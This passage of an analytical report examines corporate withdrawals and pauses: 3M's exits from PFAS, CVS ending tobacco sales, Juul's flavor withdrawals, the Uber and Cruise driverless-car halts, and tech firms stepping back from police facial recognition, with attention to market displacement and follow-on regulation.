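Ouyang and colleagues leave out sources such as treated textiles and carpets, which helps explain their lower figures for PFOS. That omission can't explain why their 2016 figure for PFOA is higher than Song and colleagues' 2009 figure, which has a 95 percent range of 6.5 to 172.7 tonnes. Both inventories show emissions falling in recent years. Song and colleagues also estimate that China's PFOS emissions grew more than 18-fold between 2000 and 2009, so pollution grew rapidly for people living near Chinese plating works in the decade after 3M's exit, even as the world total fell.

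### The second withdrawal

3M still faced the lawsuits it had hoped to avoid. Minnesota Public Radio (2005) reported that a worker at the Alabama plant that had made Scotchgard chemicals sued in 2002, and that neighbors of the plant and residents of Minnesota sued in 2004. 3M later settled with the state of Minnesota for $850 million. Leaving the business had prevented further pollution, but the pollution from the previous four decades remained.

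On December 20, 2022, 3M announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. Its PFAS products were mainly fluoropolymers, fluorinated fluids and additives. Investigate Midwest reports that they brought in $1.3 billion a year, about 3 percent of 3M's revenue, and that the five plants involved employed about 3,000 people. 3M expected the exit to cost between $1.3 billion and $2.3 billion before tax, according to Fortune (2022).

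This time the company talked less about responsibility. Its chief executive, Mike Roman, cited "accelerating regulatory trends" and customers' unease, and said "we don't see a viable business in the future". Philippe Grandjean, a Harvard researcher who had been an expert witness for Minnesota against 3M, called the exit a decision to cut losses. 3M's shares closed about 1 percent lower that day. They had already fallen by roughly 30 percent that year, partly because of lawsuits over military earplugs. One estimate put the possible PFAS liability at $30 billion.

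In June 2023 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers between $10.3 billion and $12.5 billion over PFAS in drinking water. Even the lower figure is more than thirty times the annual sales that 3M gave up in 2000. Stopping production earlier would probably have saved 3M far more than those sales were worth, because each year of production added to the eventual bill.

3M committed to stop making PFAS by the deadline, but only to "work to discontinue" PFAS in everything it sold. In early 2025 it told investors that it would stop making PFAS on schedule, but that parts it bought from other companies, such as circuit boards and batteries, could still contain them.

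Some of 3M's customers were likely to buy the same materials elsewhere. Chemours, Japan's Daikin and India's Gujarat Fluorochemicals kept making fluoropolymers. Makers of computer chips and aircraft use these plastics because they withstand heat and corrosive chemicals, and can't easily replace them. Competitors were therefore much better placed to take 3M's customers than in 2000, when buyers could switch to a stain repellent with a shorter carbon chain.

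New laws are hard to attribute to 3M's second exit, because regulation was already tightening and was one of 3M's reasons for leaving. The European Union's chemicals agency published a proposal to restrict PFAS as a class in February 2023, seven weeks after 3M's announcement, but five governments had been preparing it since well before 3M acted. France banned PFAS in cosmetics, clothing and ski wax from January 2026, with some exceptions. Chemical Watch reports that Denmark's ban on PFAS in consumer clothing and shoes applies from July 1. Minnesota, 3M's home state, has banned PFAS since 2025 in eleven kinds of product, including cookware and carpets. None of these three bans stops a competitor from making the industrial plastics and fluids that 3M gave up.

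## CVS drops cigarettes and Juul drops flavoured pods

3M sold mainly to other manufacturers, whose later purchases are hard to trace. Cigarettes and e-cigarettes go through shop checkouts, so researchers could follow what people bought after CVS and Juul withdrew products. CVS, the second-largest American drugstore chain, stopped selling tobacco in September 2014, and most of its cigarette customers went on buying cigarettes elsewhere. Juul Labs, the leading maker of e-cigarettes, withdrew most of its flavors between November 2018 and November 2019 because teenagers were using them. Many Juul customers switched to another Juul flavor, while teenagers increasingly chose flavored disposable e-cigarettes, which a new federal policy mostly did not target.

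### What CVS gave up

On February 5, 2014, CVS announced that its more than 7,600 stores would stop selling tobacco by October 1. In its press release, *CVS Caremark to Stop Selling Tobacco at all CVS/pharmacy Locations* (2014), the company estimated that this would cost it $2 billion a year in revenue and about 17 cents a share in earnings. Half of that revenue came from tobacco and half from other things smokers bought on the same visit, according to Wahba (2016). Analysts expected CVS to take in $132.9 billion that year and earn $4.47 a share, so it was giving up about 1.5 percent of its revenue and 4 percent of its profit.

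CVS had a commercial reason to stop selling cigarettes. Its Caremark division managed prescription-drug benefits for employers and Medicare, and CVS expected that business to grow by 7.25 to 8.5 percent in 2014, compared with 2 to 3.25 percent for its shops (Lincoln Daily News, 2014). CVS also ran more than 800 walk-in clinics. Selling cigarettes was awkward for a company that also sold health care, and CVS hoped its new quit-smoking programs would help it win corporate contracts.

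The cigarette market was shrinking too, with US sales down 31 percent in ten years, but drugstores' share of it had been growing. Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking organization, reports that pharmacies' cigarette sales rose 23 percent between 2005 and 2009 while total sales fell 17 percent. CVS could probably have kept selling cigarettes profitably for years.

CVS shares fell 67 cents on the day to close at $65.44, according to the Washington Examiner's *CVS and Level 3 are big market movers* (2014). That was a fall of 1 percent, while Walgreens rose almost 4 percent and Rite Aid 2 percent. Andersen and Bauhoff (2017), in *The Share Price Effect of CVS Health's Announcement to Stop Selling Tobacco*, compared CVS with similar large companies and confirmed the pattern. They conclude that investors expected smokers to switch shops. But they found that shares in Altria, which makes Marlboro,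 fell too, and suggest that investors thought other chains might follow CVS.

*On business short-termism* (Gooding and Stephenson, 2018) reports that a year later CVS shares had risen about twice as much as its competitors'. Over so long a period, the rise can't be credited to dropping tobacco, because CVS's other businesses were growing. AJMC reports that earnings from benefits management more than made up for the lost tobacco sales. The stores did less well. *Unhealthy Sales*, from the Foster School of Business, describes research by Ali Goli and Pradeep Chintagunta in which dropping tobacco cut a national pharmacy chain's store sales by as much as 4 percent.

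### How many smokers stopped buying

The best-known study of the effect on smokers is *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, by Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017). All six authors worked for CVS at the time, and four owned its shares. CVS also paid for the study, helped design it and approved the article.

The study's first part used a panel of households that scan and report everything they buy. The researchers sorted the households by where they had bought cigarettes in the summer of 2014, then counted how many went at least six months without buying any during the following year.

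| Where the household bought cigarettes | Households | Stopped buying | Likelihood of stopping, after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 31% | 1.38 (1.06–1.81) |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 11% | 0.82 (0.61–1.09) |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 19% | 1 (reference) |

The CVS-only households were light buyers. Half had bought four packs or fewer in three months, so many of them would have stopped anyway. After the researchers adjusted for this and for differences such as income, these households were still 38 percent more likely to stop than households that never bought cigarettes at CVS. A comparison with the previous year also showed a rise in the share that stopped, from 17 percent to 27 percent after the withdrawal, though the 27 percent was only 25 households.

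These figures allow a rough estimate of displacement, the share of CVS's lost cigarette sales that moved to other shops. If the 38 percent figure is right, about 24 percent of CVS-only households would have stopped buying cigarettes without the withdrawal, and the withdrawal led roughly another 7 or 8 in every hundred to stop. About 90 percent of the households that would otherwise have kept buying did so at another shop. Households that used several shops affect the estimate more, because they had bought about three-quarters of the panel's CVS packs. They were no more likely to stop than people who never shopped at CVS. Displacement was therefore probably above 90 percent, although this calculation leaves out smokers who only cut down.

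In the study's second part, Polinski and colleagues compared shop sales in 13 states where CVS had at least 15 percent of the market with sales in Colorado, Oregon and Washington, which had no CVS stores. The data covered the 32 months before the withdrawal and the eight months after it, and the comparison adjusted for the season, cigarette taxes and state spending on tobacco control. Purchases per smoker in the CVS states fell by a further 0.14 packs each month relative to the other three states, with no immediate drop at the withdrawal. Over eight months, the widening gap added up to 5.31 fewer packs per smoker, or 95 million fewer packs in total.

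That total is probably much too high. The researchers left out an initial rise of 0.52 packs a month in the CVS states because it wasn't statistically significant. Including it would reduce the total to a little over one pack per smoker. Ninety-five million packs is also close to everything CVS would have sold nationwide in eight months, which is about 110 million packs, based on tobacco sales of $1 billion a year at about $6 a pack. If the total were right, hardly any of CVS's customers could have gone to other shops, which contradicts the household data. With only three states for comparison, some unrelated local change could also have produced the gap.

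Researchers without CVS funding found smaller effects. *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers following CVS Health's tobacco-free pharmacy* (Phillips, Ahern and colleagues, 2022) used a large government survey of people in metropolitan areas. Daily smokers smoked as much as before. In the areas with the most CVS stores, people who smoked only on some days had about 0.4 fewer cigarettes on those days, from an average of four. That result depends on a comparison with only about 170 nondaily smokers in areas without a CVS. But the same test found no effect for Rite Aid, which still sold cigarettes, and this makes coincidence less likely.

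*Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020) reports that attempts to quit rose by 2.21 percent among smokers in counties with many CVS stores. There was no effect in rural areas and no shift from daily to occasional smoking. Attempts to quit often fail, and Chicago Booth Review's *Should Drug Stores Be in the Tobacco Business?* reports that Goli and Chintagunta found little evidence that decisions like CVS's change smokers' overall behavior.

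These results are reasonably consistent with each other. Occasional smokers often buy on impulse when they see a display, so removing the display probably made some of them buy less. Someone who smokes 14 cigarettes a day will go to the gas station instead. Convenience stores made more than three-quarters of tobacco sales and could easily serve CVS's customers without raising their prices.

### Rivals keep selling, and some states ban it

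Walgreens and Rite Aid said on the day of the announcement that they would keep selling cigarettes for now. In 2015, about 79 percent of American pharmacies still sold tobacco. According to Fortune (2019), both chains needed the shoppers cigarettes brought in because their sales outside the pharmacy were falling. Both raised their minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2019, soon after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criticized them for selling to minors. Rite Aid went bankrupt and had closed all its stores by October 2025.

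Walmart stopped selling cigarettes in some stores in 2022 but said it did not plan to stop everywhere, Fortune (2022) reported. A Goldman Sachs analyst quoted by KFF Health News estimated that Walmart sold less than 5 percent of the country's cigarettes, and expected its cigarette customers to go to other shops. *Ending the Sale of Tobacco in California Pharmacies* (Gordon, Corelli and colleagues, 2026), a brief in favor of a statewide ban, reports that by January 2026 none of Walmart's 273 California stores with pharmacies had a license to sell tobacco, but 358 of the 489 Walgreens there did.

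Some US cities banned tobacco sales in pharmacies before CVS dropped cigarettes. San Francisco was the first, in 2008, and Boston followed. Statewide bans came later, in Massachusetts in 2018, New York in 2020 and Maine in 2025. More than 250 municipalities now have a ban. CVS showed legislators that a large chain could survive without cigarettes, which may have helped the state bans, but campaigners were already winning local bans before then.

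CVS also stood to gain from a ban, which would take away the extra shoppers that cigarettes still brought to Walgreens. Vaping360, a vaping trade site with an interest in the dispute, reports that CVS became a major donor to anti-tobacco groups, which then pressed Walgreens and other chains to stop selling cigarettes.

### Juul withdraws its flavors in stages

Juul's e-cigarette was about the size of a USB stick and vaporized nicotine liquid from prefilled cartridges called pods. By December 2018 Juul had about 75 percent of US e-cigarette sales (Ali, Diaz and colleagues, 2020, *E-cigarette Unit Sales, by Product and Flavor Type*). The share of high school students who had vaped in the past month rose by 78 percent in one year, to 20.8 percent in 2018. E-cigarettes are probably much less harmful than cigarettes for adults who would otherwise smoke, so the main hazard was teenage use.

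E-cigarettes had legally needed FDA authorization since 2016, and Juul could sell its products only because the agency had postponed enforcement. In September 2018 the FDA gave Juul and four other brands 60 days to present plans for reducing teenage use, and threatened to take flavored products off the market. It also made a surprise inspection of Juul's headquarters.

In November 2018, as the deadline expired, Juul stopped supplying shops with mango, fruit, crème brûlée and cucumber pods but kept selling them on its website, which checked buyers' ages. Mint, menthol and tobacco pods stayed in the shops, although mint and mango had been high school students' favorite flavors, according to *High school students' use of JUUL pod flavors*. Two days after Juul's announcement, the FDA proposed keeping flavored e-cigarettes out of shops that minors could enter, with the same three exceptions.

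E-cigarette sales kept growing. By August 2019, mint made up nearly half of all cartridge sales, and shops were selling a record 22 million units every four weeks. In the 2019 National Youth Tobacco Survey, 27.5 percent of high school students reported vaping in the past month.

Pressure on Juul increased in September 2019. The FDA warned the company that it was illegally marketing its product as safer than cigarettes, and the Trump administration announced a plan to take every flavor except tobacco off the market. Doctors were also reporting an outbreak of severe lung injuries among people who vaped, which investigators later linked mainly to an additive in cannabis products. On October 17, Juul ended online sales of every flavor except tobacco, menthol and mint. It stopped selling mint on November 7, two days after researchers published evidence that it was popular with teenagers, leaving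 only tobacco and menthol.

### From mint to menthol

Between August 2019 and May 2020, four-week sales of mint cartridges fell by about 9.3 million units across all brands. Sales of menthol cartridges rose by about 6.4 million units, roughly two-thirds of the drop in mint, and sales of tobacco-flavored cartridges rose by about 0.6 million. These figures come from multiplying total sales by each flavor's share in Ali and colleagues' data.

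Sales data can't show that the same people switched. But *Response to Flavored Cartridge/Pod-Based Product Ban among Adult JUUL Users* found that mint was the most popular flavor among surveyed users before Juul withdrew it, and that menthol was the most popular afterwards. Many of them found the change easy because both contained nicotine. Juul was therefore partly replacing its withdrawn product with another of its own. The usual definition of displacement leaves this out because it focuses on other suppliers.

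Over the same months, disposable e-cigarettes grew from 10.3 percent of sales to 19.8 percent. Because the total market had shrunk, their sales rose by only about 1.1 million units, far less than the growth in menthol. The figures exclude online sales and specialist vape shops, which together made up about half the market, so the real increase was probably larger. Most of these disposables came in fruit, candy and other sweet flavors, the kinds Juul had stopped selling.

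Teenagers moved to disposables much faster. Among high school students who vaped, the share using disposables rose from 2.4 percent in 2019 to 26.5 percent in 2020. But the proportion of students who vaped at all fell to 19.6 percent, and e-cigarettes as a whole lost far more teenage users than disposables gained.

### The rule that left out disposables

On January 2, 2020, the FDA announced that it would act against cartridge-based e-cigarettes in any flavor except tobacco and menthol, the two flavors Juul still sold. This follow-on regulation held Juul's competitors to the same limit, but Juul's withdrawal was only a small part of the reason for it. The government had already been moving toward a much broader ban because of teenage vaping.

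Disposables remained illegal because they lacked authorization, but the FDA's policy made them a lower enforcement priority unless a manufacturer marketed them to minors or did too little to keep minors from buying them. The policy treated refillable devices, which vape shops sold mostly to adults, the same way. The agency concentrated on cartridges because teenagers in the 2019 survey mostly used them. But teenagers were already changing products by the time it acted. Students filled in the 2020 survey between January and mid-March, and the policy took effect only in February.

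Puff Bar, a cheap disposable e-cigarette in flavors such as mango and watermelon, benefited most at first. In July 2020 the FDA told the company to remove its flavored products, and Puff Bar suspended its US sales. It returned in early 2021 with nicotine that it said was synthetic. The law at the time covered only nicotine from tobacco, so the company argued that the FDA had no authority over its products. In the 2021 youth survey, 26 percent of high school students who vaped named Puff Bar as their usual brand, and fewer than 6 percent named Juul. Congress extended the law to synthetic nicotine in March 2022.

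Other brands, most of them made in China, soon replaced Puff Bar. By December 2022, disposables made up just over half of the e-cigarette units sold in the shops that the government tracked. Elf Bar was the most common brand among teenagers by 2023. That May the FDA told customs officers to detain its products, but importers used new brand names and mislabeled shipments.

Enforcement later became stricter. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FDA over its refusal to authorize flavored products, and that September officials announced the seizure of 4.7 million illegal e-cigarettes in Chicago, the largest such operation until then. Flavored disposables nevertheless remained easy to buy. Juul won authorization for its tobacco and menthol pods in July 2025, but its other flavors did not return, as *Cross-sectional comparison of sociodemographic and tobacco use characteristics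 of U.S. adults* notes. Some large retailers also went back to selling authorized e-cigarettes. Kroger had resumed sales in 2023, and Gordon and colleagues report that Walgreens, which had stopped in 2019, decided to do the same under new owners.

Teenage vaping still fell a long way, to 7.8 percent of high school students in 2024. It is impossible to say how much of this came from Juul's withdrawal, because the lung injuries frightened people, Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, and the pandemic closed schools a few months later. Disposables took over much of the shrinking teenage market.

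The FDA had written its rule around cartridges, the design used by the product that caused the original problem. Teenagers wanted nicotine in an appealing flavor, and disposables supplied it without a cartridge. Limiting flavors in every kind of device would have closed that gap in the rule, but it would also have taken flavored products away from adults who used them instead of smoking. The agency would still have had to stop the imports, and Elf Bar's later history suggests that this was at least as hard as writing the rule.

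### Altria's investment

Altria withdrew its own pod e-cigarettes in October 2018, telling the FDA that pods were contributing to teenage use. Two months later it paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul. By the end of 2022 it valued that stake at $250 million, and in March 2023 it exchanged the shares for a license to some of Juul's heated-tobacco technology.

The dates make it hard to blame this loss on Juul's withdrawals. Altria bought its stake five weeks after Juul had taken the fruit flavors out of shops, so it knew about that decision when it agreed to the price. It announced its first write-down, of $4.5 billion, a week before Juul gave up mint, though by then the government had threatened to ban the flavor. In January 2020 it wrote off another $4.1 billion, which it attributed mainly to the growing number of lawsuits against Juul. In June 2022 the FDA ordered all of Juul's products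 off the market. A court quickly suspended the order and the agency withdrew it two years later, but by then Altria had written off nearly all of its investment. Losing mint must have reduced Juul's sales, but keeping it would not have protected the company from the lawsuits, and the FDA would have banned mint pods within three months anyway.

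## Uber and Cruise halt their driverless cars

CVS could have put cigarettes back on its shelves within a week, but a company that pauses development of a new technology can't return so easily, because its rivals keep learning while it waits. Uber stopped testing self-driving cars in March 2018 after one killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and it gave up its self-driving unit less than three years later. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped its driverless cars in October 2023 after one dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis fourteen months later. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept its cars driving through both halts and now leads the American robotaxi market.

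### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit her at 39 miles an hour. According to the federal investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The system was designed not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable. It relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in, but she had been looking down at her phone.

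The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The previous autumn, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

Uber stopped testing the next day in all its locations, including Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests in his state a week later. *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor* (Korosec, 2018) calls the suspension notable because Ducey had used light regulation to attract technology companies. Uber's halt was therefore voluntary at first, and remained largely so outside Arizona.

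A few other companies also paused their tests. Toyota stopped its hands-off tests on US public roads because of the possible emotional effect on its test drivers, Carrier Management (2018) reported, and the tests were still suspended more than a month later. Nvidia, which supplied technology for Uber's cars, paused its road tests nine days after the crash until it could learn more about the cause, according to CNN (2018). The startup nuTonomy stopped testing in Boston because city officials asked it to, and The Drive reported that they let it resume within days.

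Waymo continued its driverless car program. On the day Nvidia paused, Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, an order worth more than $1.3 billion at list price, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo, Jaguar Team Up With 20,000-Car Self-Driving Fleet*. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said its system would have avoided hitting Herzberg, but he declined to say whether the industry needed new rules. That December, Waymo began charging for rides around Phoenix, two weeks before Uber resumed testing.

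Uber restarted on December 20 with a few cars in Pittsburgh, after getting Pennsylvania's permission. It had put a second person back in each car, restored the Volvo's emergency braking and set up a separate safety department. In December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, a startup, in exchange for shares rather than cash. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora, which left it with about 26 percent of the combined company. Uber had reasons to leave besides the crash, since it was losing money and the pandemic had cut demand for rides.

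### Cruise loses its permits

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

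Cruise made its position much worse by how it reported the crash. The next morning, its employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video, but technical problems cut off the part that showed the dragging. They sent the full video that day, but NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise's written reports left out the dragging until November 3. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had withheld the same footage from it, which Cruise disputed.

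The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The main reasons it gave in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver.

Two days after California's DMV ordered Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads, Cruise stopped them everywhere else. About 400 had been operating in San Francisco and 200 in Austin, Houston and Phoenix, according to *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023). California had therefore forced about two-thirds of the cars off the road, and Cruise chose to withdraw the rest, although a federal investigation was already under way. Cruise soon stopped its supervised tests as well, which the order had not required.

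Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and his co-founder Dan Kan resigned in November. In December the company fired nine executives and announced that it was laying off about 900 of its 3,800 employees, Shepardson reported. The official penalties were tiny by comparison:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500, the maximum for 15 days of withholding information |
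| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000, with prosecution deferred for three years |

The penalties came to about $2.1 million in total. According to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024), Cruise cost General Motors $1.3 billion in 2024, so the penalties equaled less than a day's spending.

### General Motors gives up

In June 2024 General Motors (GM) gave Cruise another $850 million, enough to last into early 2025. Cruise's cars were back on the road in Dallas and Houston, each with a person ready to take over, and the company hoped to return to California too. But on December 10 GM said it would stop funding robotaxis. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since buying it in 2016. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive" market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

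General Motors' shares rose 3.2 percent in after-hours trading following the December announcement but ended the week back where they started, according to NBC Washington's *From growth to gone*. Investors had once valued Cruise at more than $30 billion, but a Wells Fargo analyst explained that most investors had already stopped counting it in their valuations. The December share price is therefore a poor measure of what the 2023 halt cost.

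The halt probably hastened Cruise's end but may not have caused it. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable accident, because robotaxis needed years of heavy spending before they could make a profit. Cruise had used up $1.4 billion in 2023 before the halt. Still, the halt left General Motors paying most of the cost of a robotaxi company with almost none of the revenue or progress.

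### What a pause costs in learning time

Driverless software improves partly through driving. Cars encounter situations the engineers didn't foresee, and the engineers change the software and test it in simulation, then on the road. During a halt, the cars stop encountering new situations, but engineers can keep working on the old ones. Uber's engineers improved their software during the company's halt. When they simulated the Tempe crash with the September 2018 version, it recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But they had already studied that crash in detail, so the test doesn't show how the software would have handled an unfamiliar one.

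A company that halts its driverless cars can lose much more time than the official halt lasts. Uber was off public roads for nine months, but twenty months after the crash it was still driving only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour, compared with up to 45 before the crash. California did not give it a new testing permit until February 2020, Silicon UK's *Uber To Relaunch Self-Driving Vehicle Tests In California* reported. Cruise had still not restarted its driverless service when General Motors stopped paying for it. A company that halts has to regain permits, public trust and often staff before it can start catching up. It also keeps paying its engineers during the halt, as does an AI lab that pauses training.

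A narrower pause can do a company much less harm. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9 percent below June (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In September they rose to a record 357,000. Waymo had kept the rest of its service running, and it had no rival of similar size to take its passengers.

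### Waymo fills the space

Waymo's own figures for 2023 to 2025 show how quickly it grew after Cruise stopped. The city count for 2026 is from Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and the fleet size is from Stumpf (2026), *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

| Year | Rides | Cities at end of period | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 700,000 | 2 | a few hundred |
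| 2024 | over 4 million | 3 | about 700 |
| 2025 | over 14 million | 5 | about 2,500 |
| 2026, to September or October | 1.5 million in California in September alone | 14 | about 4,000 |

Cruise had been running driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Houston, Austin, Dallas and Miami. Waymo now operates in all six. Bloomberg's estimates of its fleets, cited in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to more than 2,300 cars in those cities, about four times as many as Cruise had in total. Most of Waymo's passengers there had never been Cruise customers, so its growth mostly did not come from capturing Cruise's market. Waymo had been developing its cars since 2009 and would have expanded anyway, but Cruise's exit let it do so without a close competitor.

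Other companies launched services later. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Amazon's Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas that September and in San Francisco in November. The two halts took Uber and Cruise out of the race, but they don't seem to have slowed the technology's spread by much.

### Few new rules

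Regulators mostly didn't hold Cruise's failures against other driverless car companies, though the investor Reilly Brennan warned after Cruise's suspension that in this industry "all failures are shared as a group". California suspended Cruise but left Waymo's permits in place. San Francisco's city attorney asked the state to reverse its approval of wider robotaxi service, but in August 2026 the utilities commission let Waymo expand across 18 counties.

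The main federal rule is a June 2021 NHTSA order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It came more than three years after the Tempe crash and also covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, so Uber's halt did little to bring it about. The order made it possible to punish Cruise for its incomplete reports, but it sets no standard that a car must meet before driving on public roads. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reported that the accident investigators had asked NHTSA that year to create a review process for test vehicles. NHTSA still had none when the Cruise car injured the woman in San Francisco. In 2025 it loosened the reporting order, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes.

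California went somewhat further with a law, signed in September 2024, that lets police report driverless cars' traffic violations to the DMV from July 2026. The DMV also proposed broader rules in April 2025. The 2024 law applies to all operators, including Waymo, so it is the closest this case comes to follow-on regulation. But legislators were responding more to the injury and to complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic and fire engines than to Cruise's decision to stop its cars in other states.

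In Congress, the Tempe death may have helped defeat a bill the industry wanted. The House had passed a version in September 2017 that would have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 vehicles a year that didn't meet existing safety standards, and would have stopped states from setting their own rules on how the cars performed. Several Democratic senators already thought the Senate's version was too weak on safety, and the death strengthened their case. The bill expired at the end of 2018 and several later attempts failed, so Congress didn't give the companies the freedom they had asked for or set a federal safety standard.

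### Did the safer company win?

If Waymo's cars are much safer than those of the companies that stopped, its growth is a good result and shouldn't be counted as danger shifted from those companies to Waymo. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Hubbard counts 201 collisions in California's data for the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. The state includes any contact, however slight, so this rate can't be compared with ordinary crash statistics for human drivers.

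Critics point out that Waymo's employees wrote the main studies and that the choice of human benchmark affects the results. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has also stressed that Waymo had driven too few miles to show whether its cars prevent deaths. American drivers cause roughly one death every 80 million miles, so average drivers would probably have caused no more than one death over the distance in the 2025 study. A low crash rate also does not rule out dangerous behavior in particular situations. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

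Comparisons per mile also don't account for the miles Waymo's cars drive empty. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly 48 percent of Waymo's California miles had no passenger aboard, whereas a private car always carries at least its driver. If the 85 percent reduction holds across all of Waymo's California miles, including the empty ones, the reduction per mile of passenger travel is still about 70 percent.

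There is good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers, but not yet enough to settle whether they cause fewer deaths. There is also strong evidence, from what investigators found in Tempe, that Waymo was more careful than Uber. But the result depended on which company stopped. Uber and Cruise halted because their own cars had hurt people, and that left the field to a competitor with a better record. If Waymo had paused out of caution in 2017, while Uber was cutting its crews to put more cars on the road, the more careful company would have lost time to learn.

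## IBM, Amazon and Microsoft step back from police facial recognition

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stepped back from police facial recognition in June 2020, during nationwide protests over the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, rather than after an accident of their own, as Uber and Cruise did. IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred police from using its version for a year. Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until Congress passed a law regulating the technology, which Congress never did. None of the three had much police business to lose, and the specialist firms that supplied most police departments kept selling to them.

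### Checking a face and searching for one

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, then measures how similar two lists are. If the similarity passes a threshold, the software reports a match. A phone or a passport gate makes only one comparison, between the person in front of the camera and the person they claim to be. Police usually compare a picture of someone unknown, often a still from a security camera, with every face in a database of mug shots or driver's licenses.

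Searching a database gives the software far more chances to be wrong than checking a passport does. If the software has a chance f of wrongly matching two strangers, searching N faces produces about N × f false matches on average. If f is one in a million, someone using another person's passport would almost never get through the gate, but a search of ten million photos would turn up about ten innocent people. If the culprit isn't in the database, every match is false. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones.

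In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mug shots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). That is about one false match in every 480,000 comparisons, but it affected 5 percent of Congress. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold, which was lower than the one Amazon recommended for police.

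### The evidence on errors

The most influential study of the period, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested gender classification rather than either kind of matching. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii to classify 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe as male or female. No product's error rate exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women the rate was 20.8 percent for Microsoft, 34.5 percent for Megvii and 34.7 percent for IBM.

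The companies improved quickly once the results were public. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test later that year, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent and IBM's to 17 percent. Amazon's, which they measured for the first time, was 31 percent. Amazon replied correctly that guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying them, but it had not given outsiders a good way to check identification, the task that mattered. Neither Amazon nor IBM had submitted an algorithm to the tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*. Microsoft had, and it finished near the top in several categories of database search in 2018.

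For a December 2019 report, NIST tested 189 face-matching algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In database searches, African American women had the highest rate of false matches. But the differences varied greatly between algorithms, and one from the Japanese company NEC showed no detectable bias in searches.

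Accuracy has improved since then, and with good photographs the best algorithms now fail to find the right person in well under 1 percent of searches. But the software that police use still makes more errors for some groups than for others. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system that searches the national police database and published the results in December 2025. At one threshold setting, searches produced a false match for 0.04 percent of white subjects, 4 percent of Asian subjects and 5.5 percent of black subjects.

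### Three announcements in four days

The three companies promised quite different things.

| Company | Date in 2020 | What it stopped | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | June 8 | General-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | No end date |
| Amazon | June 10 | Police use of Rekognition | One year, later extended until further notice |
| Microsoft | June 11 | Sales to US police departments | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

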